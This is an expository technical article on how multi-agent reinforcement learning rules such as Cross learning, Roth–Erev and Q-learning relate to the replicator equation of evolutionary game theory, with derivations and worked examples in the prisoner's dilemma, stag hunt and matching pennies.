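# Correspondences between evolutionary dynamics and multi-agent learning algorithms

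## Games, learners and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory describes how the mix of behaviours in a population changes as the more successful behaviours spread. Multi-agent learning, a part of machine learning, studies programs, or agents, that improve by trial and error while they interact. The two fields began separately, but for a number of learning algorithms, the average change in an agent's behaviour obeys the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection, or a close relative of it. Researchers can therefore work out mathematically where a group of learning agents is likely to end up, and whether it will settle at all. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, lists tuning parameters and designing new algorithms among the practical uses of this connection.

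### Games and the agents that play them

The simplest kind of two-player game is a table of payoffs. The first player picks a row and the second simultaneously picks a column, and the cell where they meet holds a payoff for each. When row $i$ meets column $j$, the first player receives $a_{ij}$ and the second receives $b_{ij}$. The two tables $A$ and $B$ define the game completely. Three games serve as running examples, with the payoffs that Bloembergen and colleagues use. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

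| Game (action 1, action 2) | Both play 1 | First plays 1, second plays 2 | First plays 2, second plays 1 | Both play 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A policy is the list of probabilities with which a player chooses each action. Game theorists call it a mixed strategy. If the first player's policy is $x$ and the second player's is $y$, the first player's expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, the average of the entries in $A$ weighted by the probability of each pair of actions. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own policy.

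In the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff than cooperation whether the other player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would do better by cooperating. The stag hunt has two equilibria without randomness, both players hunting stag or both hunting hare, and a third in which each player hunts stag with probability 2/3. At that probability, hunting stag yields an average payoff of $4 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = 3$, the same as the certain payoff from hunting hare. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable choice, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

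A Nash equilibrium identifies strategies that players could settle on, but it doesn't explain how they would reach them. Its usual justification assumes that players know the payoff table and reason about it. The learning agents considered here have no access to the table and do not observe the other player's actions. Each agent chooses an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy. Bloembergen and colleagues call such agents independent learners because each one treats the others as noise in its environment.

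Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem if the other agents hold their policies fixed, but not once they learn too. Each change in one agent's policy alters the rewards that the other agents' actions bring. The convergence proofs for single-agent learning then no longer apply, and it is more natural to study how the agents' policies change together.

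### The replicator equation

The equation comes from a model of reproduction. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, imagined a population in which every individual uses one fixed action for life and passes it on to its offspring. Let $n_i$ be the number of individuals of type $i$, and let that number grow at a rate equal to the type's payoff $f_i$, so that $\dot n_i = f_i n_i$ (the dot means rate of change over time). The type's share of the population is $x_i = n_i/N$, where $N$ is the total. The total grows at the average payoff $\bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$, and differentiating the quotient gives

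$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[\,f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\,].$$

The bracket is the type's payoff minus the population average. A type's share grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less, so even a type with a good payoff shrinks if the average is higher. The factor $x_i$ makes growth proportional to the type's current share, so a type that is absent stays absent. The gains and losses cancel across types, so the shares always add up to one.

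When individuals meet at random and play a symmetric game, one in which both sides have the same actions and the same payoffs, type $i$ earns $(Ax)_i$ on average. This gives the one-population replicator equation:

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[\,(Ax)_i - x^\top A x\,].$$

When half the population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators earn 1.5 on average, defectors earn 3, and the population average is 2.25. The share of cooperators changes at a rate of $0.5 \times (1.5 - 2.25) = -0.375$ per unit of time.

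Two learners need two sets of equations, since each has its own policy and earns its rewards against the other's. The two-population replicator equation is

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[\,(Ay)_i - x^\top A y\,], \qquad \dot y_j = y_j\,[\,(B^\top x)_j - x^\top B y\,].$$

The payoffs of the first player's actions depend on $y$ and those of the second player's on $x$, and the players interact only through this dependence. If the game is symmetric and both players start from the same policy, their policies stay identical and the system reduces to the one-population form. Otherwise the two forms can behave differently, so an analysis of two separate agents should use the two-population version.

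With only two actions, one number describes a policy: the probability $x$ of the first action. The equation becomes

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the payoff gap, the expected payoff of the first action minus that of the second. The sign of the gap sets the direction of change. The factor $x(1-x)$ affects only the speed, which is greatest at even odds and falls to zero as the policy approaches certainty. Only payoff differences matter here. As Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note, adding a constant to a whole column of $A$ leaves the equation unchanged. For this reason matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 behaves just like the more familiar version with payoffs of 1 and −1, only at half the speed.

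### What the equation does in the three games

In what follows, $x$ and $y$ are the two players' probabilities of their first action. In the prisoner's dilemma the first player's gap is $3y - (5y + 1 - y) = -(1+y)$, which gives

$$\dot x = -x(1-x)(1+y), \qquad \dot y = -y(1-y)(1+x).$$

Both right-hand sides are negative wherever both actions are in use, so cooperation declines from every such starting point until both players defect. The decline can begin very slowly. The rate is about −0.02 when both players cooperate 99 per cent of the time, compared with −0.375 when they cooperate half the time.

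The stag hunt gives a gap of $3y - 2$ for the first player and $3x - 2$ for the second. Each player becomes more likely to hunt stag exactly when the other hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. Two players who both start at 0.7 end up hunting stag together, and two who both start at 0.6 end up hunting hare. If they start on opposite sides of two thirds, they move in opposite directions at first, and either outcome is possible. Starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 lead to stag, while 0.9 and 0.3 lead to hare. The mixed equilibrium at two thirds is a rest point, but almost any disturbance sends the players away from it. The starting policies that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction, and much of the equation's practical use is in finding the size of each basin.

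Matching pennies never settles. The equations are

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

Suppose both players favour heads. The first player is winning and shifts further towards heads, while the second is losing and shifts towards tails. Once the second player favours tails, the first begins to follow, and the cycle continues. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium have a constant of motion, a quantity that keeps its value along every path. Here the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ is constant, as one can check by differentiating its logarithm. The paths are therefore closed loops around the equilibrium. If the players start at $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.5$, both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely, and the players never reach the Nash equilibrium at the centre of the loop.

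### Reading an agent as a population

So far, the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ have stood for the shares of types in a population. The connection to learning comes from reinterpreting them as the probabilities in a single agent's policy. The table below, adapted from Bloembergen and colleagues, lists the corresponding terms.

| In a population | In a learning agent | Game theorists' word |
|---|---|---|
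| the whole population | one agent | player |
| a type of individual | an action the agent can take | action |
| the shares of the types | the agent's policy | mixed strategy |
| the fitness of a type | the reward an action brings | payoff |
| the contest individuals meet in | the agent's environment | game |

In the learning reading, there is one agent, and an action's "share" grows because the agent's update rule made that action more probable after a good reward. Nothing is born or dies, but the replicator equation still applies if it can be derived by computing the expected change in the policy under the update rule. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, observed that agents do not usually replicate, and concluded that results about replicator dynamics do not apply directly to multi-agent systems. This is a sound warning against borrowing the equation on the strength of the metaphor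 alone, but a derivation from the update rule does not depend on the metaphor. Taylor and Jonker had already allowed that individuals might switch to strategies that were doing well instead of leaving offspring, and that the shares might describe how often players use each action.

The correspondence also works in the other direction. *From Pheromones to Policies*, a 2025 paper on engineered swarms, treats a population whose members copy successful neighbours as a single learning agent, whose policy is the proportion of members choosing each action.

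Smoothness is one of two things that do not carry over so easily from populations to learners. A very large population changes smoothly because chance encounters average out over many individuals, whereas a single learner has only its own experience, and one lucky reward can shift its whole policy. Its experiences have to average out over time instead, which works only if each one changes the policy very little, meaning that the step size, or learning rate, is small. A mean-field equation is a differential equation that follows a learning rule's expected change and ignores its randomness. The replicator equation is the mean-field equation of several learning rules.

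Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants cannot invade a population that plays it. Hofbauer and Sigmund remark that this interpretation makes little sense with two populations, because the invaders never meet their own kind. The same holds for two learners that play only against each other.

The correspondence draws on work in psychology, economics and biology. In the early 1950s the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller proposed that an organism has a probability of making each possible response, and that the response it makes and the event that follows determine the next set of probabilities. Flood's *On Stochastic Learning Theory* (1952) gives a contemporary account. Bush and Mosteller's *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (1953) applied the model to dogs in avoidance training, rats in a T-shaped maze and people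 choosing between two options. Cross's *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (1973) applied stochastic learning to the theory of firms and markets. Taylor and Jonker published the replicator equation in 1978 with animal conflict in mind, and it was given that name in 1983. Börgers and Sarin's *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997) connected the two lines of work by proving that a version of Bush and Mosteller's model converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, which they described as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts's *A selection-mutation model for Q-learning in multi-agent systems* (2003) extended the link to Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value.

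*Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules* (2004) examines learning rules under which some aspect of the agent's performance improves from each period to the next. These rules vary widely, but all are related to the replicator dynamics, which helps explain why the replicator equation appears so often.

### Four strengths of claim

"Related to" can mean several things, however, and writers are not always careful about which they mean. Garrido-Merchán complains that writers on games and reinforcement learning often present loose analogies as identities. It helps to separate four claims about how learning algorithms relate to the replicator equation: identity, limit, modified limit and model.

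An identity holds when the algorithm's update is itself a replicator rule in discrete time. Taylor and Jonker gave such a rule for populations with separate generations. With a time step $\delta$ it reads

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i\,\frac{1+\delta f_i}{1+\delta \bar f}.$$

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this discrete rule is mathematically the same as linear multiplicative weights, an algorithm from computer science. The match is exact for any step size, but it does not extend to the differential equation. Taylor and Jonker had already given an example of an equilibrium that is stable under the equation and unstable under the rule. The algorithm also requires the payoff of every action at each step, which an agent that sees only its own reward does not have.

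A limit claim is weaker because the algorithm differs from the equation at any nonzero step size, and its path only approaches a solution of the equation as the steps shrink. The standard case is Cross learning, which raises the probability of the action just taken in proportion to the reward it brought. As Garrido-Merchán states the theorem, the convergence holds over any fixed, finite stretch of rescaled time, so it does not by itself establish long-run behavior. It also does not cover large steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three rules that all have the replicator equation as their limit, in a two-action game where the equation's solutions always converge. The biological rule above converged for every step size, but an exponential version of multiplicative weights became chaotic, in all but a special case, once the step was large enough.

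With a modified limit, the algorithm approaches a different equation that contains the replicator equation as one part. Q-learning is the main example. Because the agent sometimes explores actions it estimates to be worse, the equation has an extra term that pulls its strategy towards uniform randomness. Tuyls and colleagues compare this term to mutation, and it moves the equation's rest points. In the prisoner's dilemma, two Q-learning agents that explore at a constant rate keep cooperating some of the time, which the replicator equation alone would not predict.

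In the weakest case, researchers assume the equation as a model and compute its consequences without deriving it from the algorithm in question. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) simulates learning agents with the plain replicator equation, on the grounds that the equation can be derived from Q-learning. Since that derivation normally also produces the exploration term, the simulations are better read as a model of learning in general than as a prediction of how Q-learners behave.

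*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) is even further removed from any learning rule. It pairs language-model agents with different personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, records each persona's average payoff against every other, and puts the resulting table into the one-population equation to predict which personas would survive long-run competition. The payoffs are measured but the competition is hypothetical, so the forecast is only as reliable as the assumption that personas would spread in proportion to their advantage over the average payoff.

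## Deriving the equation for Cross learning

Cross learning is the simplest of the algorithms linked to the replicator equation. The derivation takes four steps, and the same four steps work for most other learning rules:

1. Write down how one experience changes the policy.
2. Average that change over everything random in the round, holding all the players' current policies fixed.
3. Shrink the step size towards zero while measuring time in proportion to it, so that the average change becomes a rate of change.
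4. Insert the payoffs of the game and read off the equation.

### The rule

Suppose an agent with policy $x$ takes action $j$ and receives a reward $r$. Cross's rule moves the policy a fraction $\alpha r$ of the way towards always taking action $j$:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha r\,(1-x_j), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i - \alpha r\,x_i \quad (i \neq j).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. In the original rule $\alpha = 1$, so the reward alone determines the fraction. The agent needs to know only which action it took and the reward it received.

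The new policy is a weighted average of the old policy and one that always chooses the action just taken, with weights $1-\alpha r$ and $\alpha r$. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1 because a negative weight could produce a negative probability. No reward in this range makes an action less likely, and even a poor action becomes more likely after the agent takes it unless its reward was zero. Better actions come to dominate because they gain more probability each time they are taken, and each gain lowers the probability of the other actions.

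Engineers arrived at the same scheme through learning automata, simple devices that choose from a finite set of actions and adjust the probability of each action after feedback. Bloembergen and colleagues note that Cross learning is equivalent to a linear reward-inaction automaton with a step size of 1. "Inaction" means that the probabilities don't change after a reward of zero.

### From the rule to the equation

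Let $f_i$ be the expected reward of action $i$ against the other player's current policy. The probability of action $i$ can change in two ways. With probability $x_i$ the agent takes action $i$ and its probability rises. With probability $x_j$ the agent takes some other action $j$, and the probability of $i$ falls. The average change is therefore

$$E[\Delta x_i] = x_i\,\alpha f_i\,(1-x_i) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,\alpha f_j\,x_i .$$

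The reward enters the rule linearly, so its mean can stand in for it. Taking out the common factor $\alpha x_i$ gives

$$E[\Delta x_i] = \alpha x_i\Big[f_i - x_i f_i - \sum_{j\neq i} x_j f_j\Big] = \alpha x_i\Big[f_i - \sum_j x_j f_j\Big].$$

The term $x_i f_i$ is just what the sum over the other actions lacked, and together they make up the average reward of the whole policy. Now count each round as $\alpha$ units of time. Dividing by $\alpha$ and letting it go to zero turns the average change into a rate:

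$$\dot x_i = x_i\Big[f_i - \sum_j x_j f_j\Big].$$

For the last step, the two players choose independently once their policies are given, so the first player's action $i$ meets column $j$ with probability $y_j$. This makes $f_i = (Ay)_i$, and the average reward becomes $x^\top A y$. The same argument for the second player completes the pair:

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[\,(Ay)_i - x^\top A y\,], \qquad \dot y_j = y_j\,[\,(B^\top x)_j - x^\top B y\,].$$

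This is the two-population replicator equation.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs up to 5, so they need dividing by 5 first. Mutual cooperation then pays 0.6, mutual defection 0.2, defecting against a cooperator 1 and cooperating against a defector 0. If both players cooperate half the time, cooperation earns $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ on average, defection earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, and the policy as a whole earns 0.45. The equation gives

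$$\dot x = 0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.45) = -0.075.$$

An actual learner never makes this average move. With a step size of 0.1, the first player's probability of cooperating goes from 0.5 to one of four equally likely values.

| First player, second player | Reward to the first | New probability of cooperating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 0.6 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
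| defect, cooperate | 1 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| defect, defect | 0.2 | 0.49 | −0.01 |

The mean of the last column is −0.0075, which is the step size times −0.075. The typical scatter around that mean is about 0.029, nearly four times as large, so we can infer almost nothing about the direction of learning from a single round. Over many rounds, the mean change, or drift, accumulates in proportion to the number of rounds, while the scatter grows only with its square root. Smaller steps fit more rounds into each unit of time, so the drift outweighs the scatter. With a step size of 1, a single successful defection against a cooperator would reduce the probability of cooperating to zero and end the learning.

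Dividing both players' payoffs by the same number changes only the speed of learning. Dividing them by different numbers, or giving the players different step sizes, changes their relative speeds and so can change where they end up. Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the equation, but it makes the algorithm noisier. For example, if one maps the payoffs into the allowed range by adding 5 and dividing by 10, the scatter in the round above is ten times the drift.

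### What Börgers and Sarin proved

Averaging gives the equation, but it does not prove that a random learner stays near the equation's solution. Börgers and Sarin's theorem supplies that proof. Norman (2023), in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, restates it as follows. Start the learners, whatever their step size, from the same policies as the solution of the replicator equation. Fix a finite time $t$. Let the step size $\alpha$ go to zero and let the number of rounds $m$ grow so that $m\alpha$ approaches $t$. Then the policies after $m$ rounds converge in probability to the solution at time $t$. In symbols, for every margin $\varepsilon > 0$,

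$$P\big(\,\lVert (x^{\alpha}_m, y^{\alpha}_m) - (x(t), y(t)) \rVert > \varepsilon\,\big) \to 0 .$$

In the rescaled prisoner's dilemma, if both players start with a one-half probability of cooperating, the equation lowers it to about 0.08 by time 10. With a step size of 0.001, time 10 is round 10,000. The theorem guarantees that the learners are very probably close to 0.08 at that point if the steps are small enough, but it gives no threshold. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 in all three running examples, and the learners' paths followed the equation closely.

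Because the time is fixed before the step size shrinks, the theorem does not cover the long run, when the approximation can fail.

Norman applies the theorem to firms whose software learns which pricing rule to use, and interprets the number of rounds as the amount of training the software needs before the replicator equation describes it well. This is a sensible way to think about rescaled time in general, because as the step size shrinks, the learner needs more rounds to change its strategy by the same amount, while the game itself doesn't speed up.

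### Aspirations and disappointing rewards

Bush and Mosteller's theory allowed for experiences that discourage an organism from repeating an action. One can model this by giving the agent an aspiration level $h$ and using the reward minus $h$ as the reinforcement, which can then be negative. With negative values, Cross's rule would still produce the replicator equation on average, but it could push the probability of a rarely used action below zero. Rewards below $h$ therefore need a different update rule, which changes the equation.

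A version with two actions is enough to show how. After a satisfying reward, the agent updates as before, with $r-h$ in place of $r$. After a disappointing one, the probability of the action it took shrinks by the fraction $\alpha(h-r)$, and the other action gains the difference. Applying the four steps to this rule gives

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,g + (1-2x)\,D, \qquad D = x\,d_1 + (1-x)\,d_2,$$

where $g$ is the payoff gap and $d_i$ is the average amount by which action $i$ falls short of the aspiration, counting satisfying rewards as zero. The first term is the replicator equation, and the second pulls the policy towards even odds whenever disappointments occur. If no reward ever falls below the aspiration, $D$ is zero and the replicator equation returns.

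Suppose that action 1 yields a payoff of 1 in 70 per cent of rounds and action 2 in 30 per cent, that both otherwise yield 0, and that the aspiration is one half. The equation becomes $\dot x = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 - x)$. The agent ends up choosing action 1 in 70 per cent of rounds, the same rate at which that action succeeds, which psychologists call probability matching. It succeeds in 58 per cent of rounds, whereas always choosing action 1 would succeed in 70 per cent. In the working-paper version of their theorem, Börgers and Sarin gave conditions under which the limit is the pure replicator equation and found that otherwise it also includes a probability-matching effect.

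A fixed aspiration can also be too high for any action to satisfy. If the actions always yield payoffs of 0.8 and 0.5 and the agent aspires to 1, it takes the better action only about 61 per cent of the time. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, Börgers and Sarin (2000) let the aspiration move towards the payoffs the agent receives. This can prevent permanent dissatisfaction with even the best action. But when payoffs are random, some of the best action's payoffs will still fall below an aspiration that tracks their average, so probability matching remains and the agent keeps departing from the best policy.

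### Rules that improve in every environment

Cross's rule is one of many possible learning rules. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin asked which rules reliably improve an agent's performance when the agent knows nothing about the environment beyond its list of actions. They studied two forms of improvement. A rule is absolutely expedient if the agent's expected payoff rises from each period to the next, and monotone if the probability of taking the best actions rises.

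These requirements tightly restrict how the rule can use payoffs. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011) report in *Learning and Risk Aversion* that a monotone rule must lower the probability of each unchosen action linearly in the payoff received. Norman describes the permitted rules as Cross learning applied to payoffs after certain linear rescalings.

A curve would fail because it can steer the agent towards the worse action. Suppose an agent applied Cross's rule to the square root of its reward. An action that always pays 0.4 would receive a reinforcement of 0.63, while a coin flip between 0 and 1, which pays 0.5 on average, would receive an average reinforcement of 0.5. Oyarzun and Sarin show that such curved responses amount to an attitude to risk, here a preference for safety. They also prove that rules in this family cannot experiment, since an action whose probability is zero must stay at zero.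 An agent that keeps trying apparently inferior actions therefore gives up the guarantee of improvement in every environment.

The guarantee assumes that the environment does not change. Under the replicator equation, the first player's own adjustment raises its expected payoff at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across its actions, as expected of a form of gradient ascent. In the prisoner's dilemma, when both players choose each action with equal probability, that rate is 0.0225. But the second player is also learning to defect, which lowers the first player's payoff at a rate of 0.0525. The first player's payoff therefore falls at a rate of 0.03, even though its own adjustments raise it.

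### The Roth–Erev rule

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a closely related rule to explain how people behave in economic experiments. Each player keeps a positive score, or propensity, $q_j$ for every action and chooses action $j$ with probability $q_j/Q$, where $Q$ is the sum of the scores. The player then adds the reward to the score of the action taken. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, describes this as drawing a ball from an urn, taking the action that matches its colour, and adding a number of balls of that colour equal to the reward. Rewards must be positive but may exceed 1.

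Written in terms of probabilities, the update for the action taken is

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \frac{r}{Q+r}\,(1-x_j).$$

This is Cross's rule with step size $1/(Q+r)$, which shrinks over time because every reward adds to $Q$. If a player's two actions each have a score of 1, a reward of 0.6 for the first action raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.615. If each score is 200, the same reward raises it only to 0.501. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) gives the expected change as the right-hand side of the replicator equation divided by $Q$, plus an error of order $1/Q^2$.

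The total $Q$ grows roughly as the average payoff times the number of rounds. Each player's speed therefore depends on how well that player has been doing, and the limiting equation is a variant due to the biologist John Maynard Smith:

$$\dot x_i = \frac{x_i\,[\,(Ay)_i - x^\top A y\,]}{x^\top A y}.$$

Time here grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each doubling of the rounds played advances it by the same amount. The denominator affects only the speed for a lone learner in a fixed environment, but with two players it can change the outcome, as in matching pennies. If we add 1 to every payoff to keep them positive and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the players' average payoffs, the logarithm of the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, which is constant under the ordinary equation, grows at the rate $(2x-1)^2(2y-1)^2/(P_1P_2)$. The player who is winning adjusts more slowly than the one who is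 losing, and the closed loops become spirals into the equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* (Beggs, 2002) proves the corresponding result for the random process itself, showing that Roth–Erev learners converge to the equilibrium in two-by-two constant-sum games with a unique mixed equilibrium.

The shrinking step also allows stronger long-run results than the Börgers–Sarin theorem gives for Cross learning. Hopkins and Posch prove that, if all scores start positive, the players converge with probability zero to any point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Ianni studies strict equilibria, in which any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, and shows that players who are close to one reach it with probability arbitrarily close to one if they have been learning for long enough.

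Adding experimentation to the rule makes it similar to stochastic fictitious play, in which players form beliefs about their opponents and choose noisy best replies. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) showed that the expected motion of both models follows a perturbed form of the replicator equation, so the same equation can describe agents that process information in quite different ways.

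### A whole population of Cross learners

So far each equation has followed one agent's policy. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, studied a large population in which every agent has its own mixed policy and updates it by Cross's rule. The state of such a population is a distribution over policies. With two actions, let $p(x,t)$ be the density of agents who take the first action with probability $x$, and let $m$ be the average of $x$ across the population. All agents face the same population and hence the same payoff gap $g(m)$, so each one's policy moves at the speed $x(1-x)\,g(m)$. No agents enter or leave, which gives

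$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\,p\;x(1-x)\,g(m)\,\big].$$

Lahkar and Seymour call the general form the replicator continuity equation. Multiplying by $x$ and integrating shows what happens to the population average:

$$\dot m = g(m)\,\big[\,m(1-m) - \mathrm{Var}(x)\,\big].$$

If all the agents share one policy, the variance is zero and the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation. Differences between agents slow the change in the average policy, so the average alone is not enough to predict how a mixed population will learn. In the rescaled prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation falls at a rate of 0.075 when every agent cooperates with probability 0.5, but at 0.048 when half the agents cooperate with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8.

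*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to any independent learner that already has a differential equation for its individual behaviour. That equation replaces the speed $x(1-x)\,g(m)$ above. All agents must use the same rule with the same settings, and agents with the same policy must receive the same reward. The derivation assumes infinitely many agents, but in the paper's simulations the resulting equation described populations of only 1,000 well.

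## Checking how well the equation approximates the algorithm

Each derivation above replaces the learner's random updates with their average. Stochastic approximation, a branch of probability theory, establishes when this replacement is justified and for how long. The answer depends mainly on whether the step size stays constant or shrinks during learning.

### Why the noise averages out

The method splits each update into a predictable part and a random part. In a form close to the one Hopkins and Posch use,

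$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\,[\,f(x_n) + \eta_n\,].$$

Here $x_n$ stands for all the players' policies after $n$ rounds, $\alpha_n$ is the step size and $f(x_n)$ is the expected direction of change. The noise $\eta_n$ is the difference between the actual and expected directions of change in the round, so its mean is zero for any current policies. The mean-field equation is $\dot x = f(x)$.

With a constant step size $\alpha$, a span $T$ of rescaled time contains $T/\alpha$ rounds. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, each round adds $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ to the variance of the policy, and the whole span adds $\alpha\sigma^2 T$. The typical deviation from the equation is therefore about $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha T}$, while the movement due to $f$ does not depend on $\alpha$. In the rescaled prisoner's dilemma at even odds, $\sigma$ is about 0.29, and the equation lowers the probability of cooperating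 by about 0.07 over one unit of time. The typical deviation over that time is 0.09 with a step size of 0.1, which is more than the movement itself, and 0.009 with a step size of 0.001. Halving the deviation requires a quarter of the step size, and therefore four times as many rounds.

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, prove a precise bound for populations. Each player position has $N$ individuals, and every $1/N$ units of time one randomly drawn individual may switch action. A switch changes a share by $1/N$, which plays the role of the step size. For a fixed time span and large enough $N$, the probability that any share strays from the equation's solution by $\varepsilon$ or more at any point in the span is at most

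$$2m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 cN},$$

where $m$ is the number of independent shares and $c$ is a positive constant for the given game, switching rule and span. Because $\varepsilon$ and $N$ enter only through $\varepsilon^2N$, typical deviations are again of the order of the square root of the step size. The bound does not cover Cross learners directly, since their steps vary in size with the reward and the current policy.

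The length of the time span matters because the equation can magnify small errors. In the stag hunt, with payoffs divided by 4 to suit Cross learning, a shared deviation from the mixed equilibrium grows like $e^{t/6}$, so random deviations of order $\sqrt\alpha$ become large after roughly $3\ln(1/\alpha)$ units of time. That is about 21 units for a step size of 0.001, and halving the step size delays this by only about two units. Near a strict Nash equilibrium, solutions converge and errors die out. Ianni shows in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement* that the Roth–Erev rule can stay close to the replicator path there over an infinite time span.

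### Steps that shrink

The usual conditions on a shrinking step size are

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty,$$

and steps proportional to $1/n$ satisfy both. The infinite sum means that rescaled time never runs out, so the learner cannot grind to a halt halfway. The finite sum means that the noise still to come has a total variance that falls towards zero. The longer such a learner has been running, the more closely it follows the equation.

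Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch showed that, under mild further conditions, the policies that the process keeps returning to form an internally chain transitive set of the equation. In such a set, one can get from any point to any other without leaving the set by following solutions for long stretches and making occasional jumps, however small the jumps are required to be. Rest points and closed loops are examples. A path from near the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt to mutual stag hunting is not, because small jumps cannot bring the players back along it.

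In matching pennies, this theorem alone does not determine whether learners end up at the centre, on a loop or at the edge. The loops lie next to one another, so small jumps lead from any loop to its neighbours, and the whole square of policy pairs is internally chain transitive.

Hopkins and Posch use a trivial game to illustrate a separate difficulty, which arises at the edges of the policy space. Each player earns 2 for action U and 1 for action D, whatever the other does. If $x$ is a player's probability of choosing U, the replicator equation for both players is $\dot x = x(1-x)$, so every solution that starts with $x > 0$ converges to $x = 1$. A solution that starts at $x = 0$ stays there, so the outcome where both players choose U does not attract every starting point, and the standard convergence theorem does not apply.

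The gap matters for the economist Brian Arthur's variant of the Roth–Erev rule, which rescales the scores after every round so that their total after $n$ rounds is $nC$, for some constant $C$. If a player keeps choosing D, each round multiplies the probability of U by $nC/(nC+1)$, so that probability falls like $n^{-1/C}$. When $C$ is below 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the player never tries U again. Under the Roth–Erev rule itself, the probability of U falls only like $1/n$, so the sum is infinite and the player is certain to return to U. Both rules have steps of order $1/n$ and follow the replicator equation up to a change of speed, but only Arthur's can end at the wrong corner.

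### Constant steps and the order of the limits

With a constant step, the noise never fades, and the match with the equation holds only for a finite time. Matching pennies shows how it fails. Let $H$ stand for the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, which stays constant under the replicator equation. Under Cross learning with payoffs of 1 and 0, only the winner of each round changes policy. If the first player wins with heads, $x(1-x)$ is multiplied by

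$$(1-\alpha)\Big(1+\alpha\,\frac{1-x}{x}\Big),$$

and the other three outcomes give similar factors. Weighted by their probabilities, the second brackets add up to exactly $1+\alpha$, whatever the policies, so

$$E[H_{n+1}] = (1-\alpha^2)\,E[H_n].$$

In rescaled time the expected product decays like $e^{-\alpha t}$. If we fix $t$ and let $\alpha$ go to zero, the decay disappears and the closed loops remain. But if we fix $\alpha$, however small, and let $t$ go to infinity, the product goes to zero and the players approach the edge of the square. The Börgers–Sarin theorem holds time fixed as the step size goes to zero, so it supports the loops, but a real learner has a fixed step size and may run indefinitely.

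Play can end in a pure profile, with each player always taking the same action, only if every payoff is positive. If the payoff is 0.75 for winning and 0.25 for losing, the replicator equation runs at half the speed but is otherwise unchanged, and any action a player takes becomes more likely. At any moment, each player has an action with probability at least one half, and the chance that both players repeat those actions forever exceeds some positive number that does not depend on their current policies. Because this holds throughout play, the players eventually settle on repeating one pair of actions forever, with probability one. None of the four pure profiles is a Nash equilibrium, and once the players have settled in one, the loser never switches to the action that would win.

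When the payoff for losing is exactly zero, the loser's policy doesn't change during a losing run, and the loser eventually tries the other action. The players then keep moving from corner to corner, staying longer each time, and never settle.

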